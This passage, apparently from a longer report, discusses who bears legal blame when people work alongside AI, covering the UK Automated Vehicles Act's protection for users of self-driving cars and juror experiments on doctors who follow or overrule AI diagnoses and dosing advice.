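- The government must have authorised the vehicle, and its self-driving feature must be on.
- The person must be in a position to take control but not be controlling the car.
- It covers how the car drives but not the person's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk or unlicensed can still be an offence.
- It ends if the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out, unless the car then breaches certain terms of its authorisation.
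- It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the person has chosen to leave, or tampering that makes the feature work where it shouldn't.

A person who has just taken over also keeps the protection for the results of what the car did earlier, as long as they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. In court, they have to prove that the car was driving itself and that the time allowed hadn't run out, so the case could depend on the car's records.

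These sections were not in force when the Act was passed. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring in the full Act from the second half of 2027. The draft safety principles that will guide vehicle authorisation were still out for consultation in September 2026, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

London's first robotaxi service didn't use the separate permit route for driverless taxis that opened in May 2026. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that the cars run on Uber with technology from the British company Wayve and have ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver. That driver may well prevent accidents, but the licence would require one even if they didn't, and the Act's protection doesn't yet apply.

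The Act matches blame to a person's ability to act more closely than the readers in the blame experiments did, because it doesn't punish someone for failing to watch a car they were told they needn't watch. Its weak point is the deadline. The slowest drivers will need longer than the car allows, and they lose their protection just as if they had ignored the request.

Drivers of partly automated cars get no protection. The BBC Science Focus opinion article *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* (2022) supports the British approach because that approach gives companies a reason to make cars safe before selling them. But the article warns that companies could avoid responsibility by selling systems that fall just short of the definition of self-driving. Companies would then have a reason to keep a human supervisor even where the supervisor adds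 little safety.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Hospitals face the same question without a comparable law. In the US, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, and several research teams have tested how AI affects their judgment. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. They considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine (2025) gives the share who sided with the patient:

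| What participants heard about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. A correct warning from the AI does make the mistake somewhat worse, because it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors see only the warnings that were right. If 5 of every 100 warnings are correct, a radiologist who accepts all of them orders 95 needless follow-ups and will probably never be sued for them, while one who dismisses the 95 false warnings and one correct one may be sued for that mistake.

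In a study published in March 2026, the same team tested whether the way a radiologist works affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed despite the AI's warning. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if they had read the scan only after the warning, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after. The heart-sound trial found no benefit from having doctors form their own view before seeing the AI's, though reading a scan twice may well catch more bleeds. A hospital could therefore adopt a routine that protects its doctors in court without knowing whether it makes patients safer.

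Treatment advice has a similar effect. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. Doctors who rejected a standard recommendation got the lowest ratings in all three groups, but they had also given an unusual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. The US adults' average ratings were:

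| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support was worth about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. For German physicians, whose colleagues advise the courts there as experts, it was worth about 0.2 points for the standard dose and 0.8 for the unusual one, though only the larger difference was statistically clear. The responses date from 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. But the US results match those of Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), who had put the same case to 2,000 US adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

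Participants in these experiments read much less than a real jury would hear, and they didn't deliberate together. If real juries react the same way, fear of a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI. That helps patients when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. When the AI is wrong, the same fear discourages doctors from overruling it, even though the override exists for those cases. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might reduce the problem, since this information made participants more lenient in the radiology experiment.

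### Whether protection makes people careless

One objection to protecting users is that people who can't be punished will stop taking care. In the redesign example, making the carmaker bear all of the harm gained society $60 million. The change would make things worse if protected drivers' carelessness caused more than $60 million in extra harm. But the maker would bear much of that extra harm, so it would have a reason to install a camera or an alarm to keep drivers attentive.

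The seriousness of the objection depends on what the user can still do. A passenger can safely read a book in a car that can drive itself, but if the car needs someone to take over within ten seconds, a passenger who falls asleep could cause a crash. Under the UK Act, users can still be prosecuted for much of what they control, such as being intoxicated, ignoring a request to take over or tampering with the equipment. Protected users also have their own safety at stake, while reviewers who approve insurance denials or medical scans don't, so the threat of a penalty may matter more for reviewers.

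None of the blame and jury experiments measured how carefully people behave under different liability rules. Once the UK law's protection is in force, researchers could test this by comparing how quickly drivers of the same car model respond to takeover requests in Britain and in a country where the driver stays liable. Comparing British response times before and after the change would also help, because British drivers may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law.
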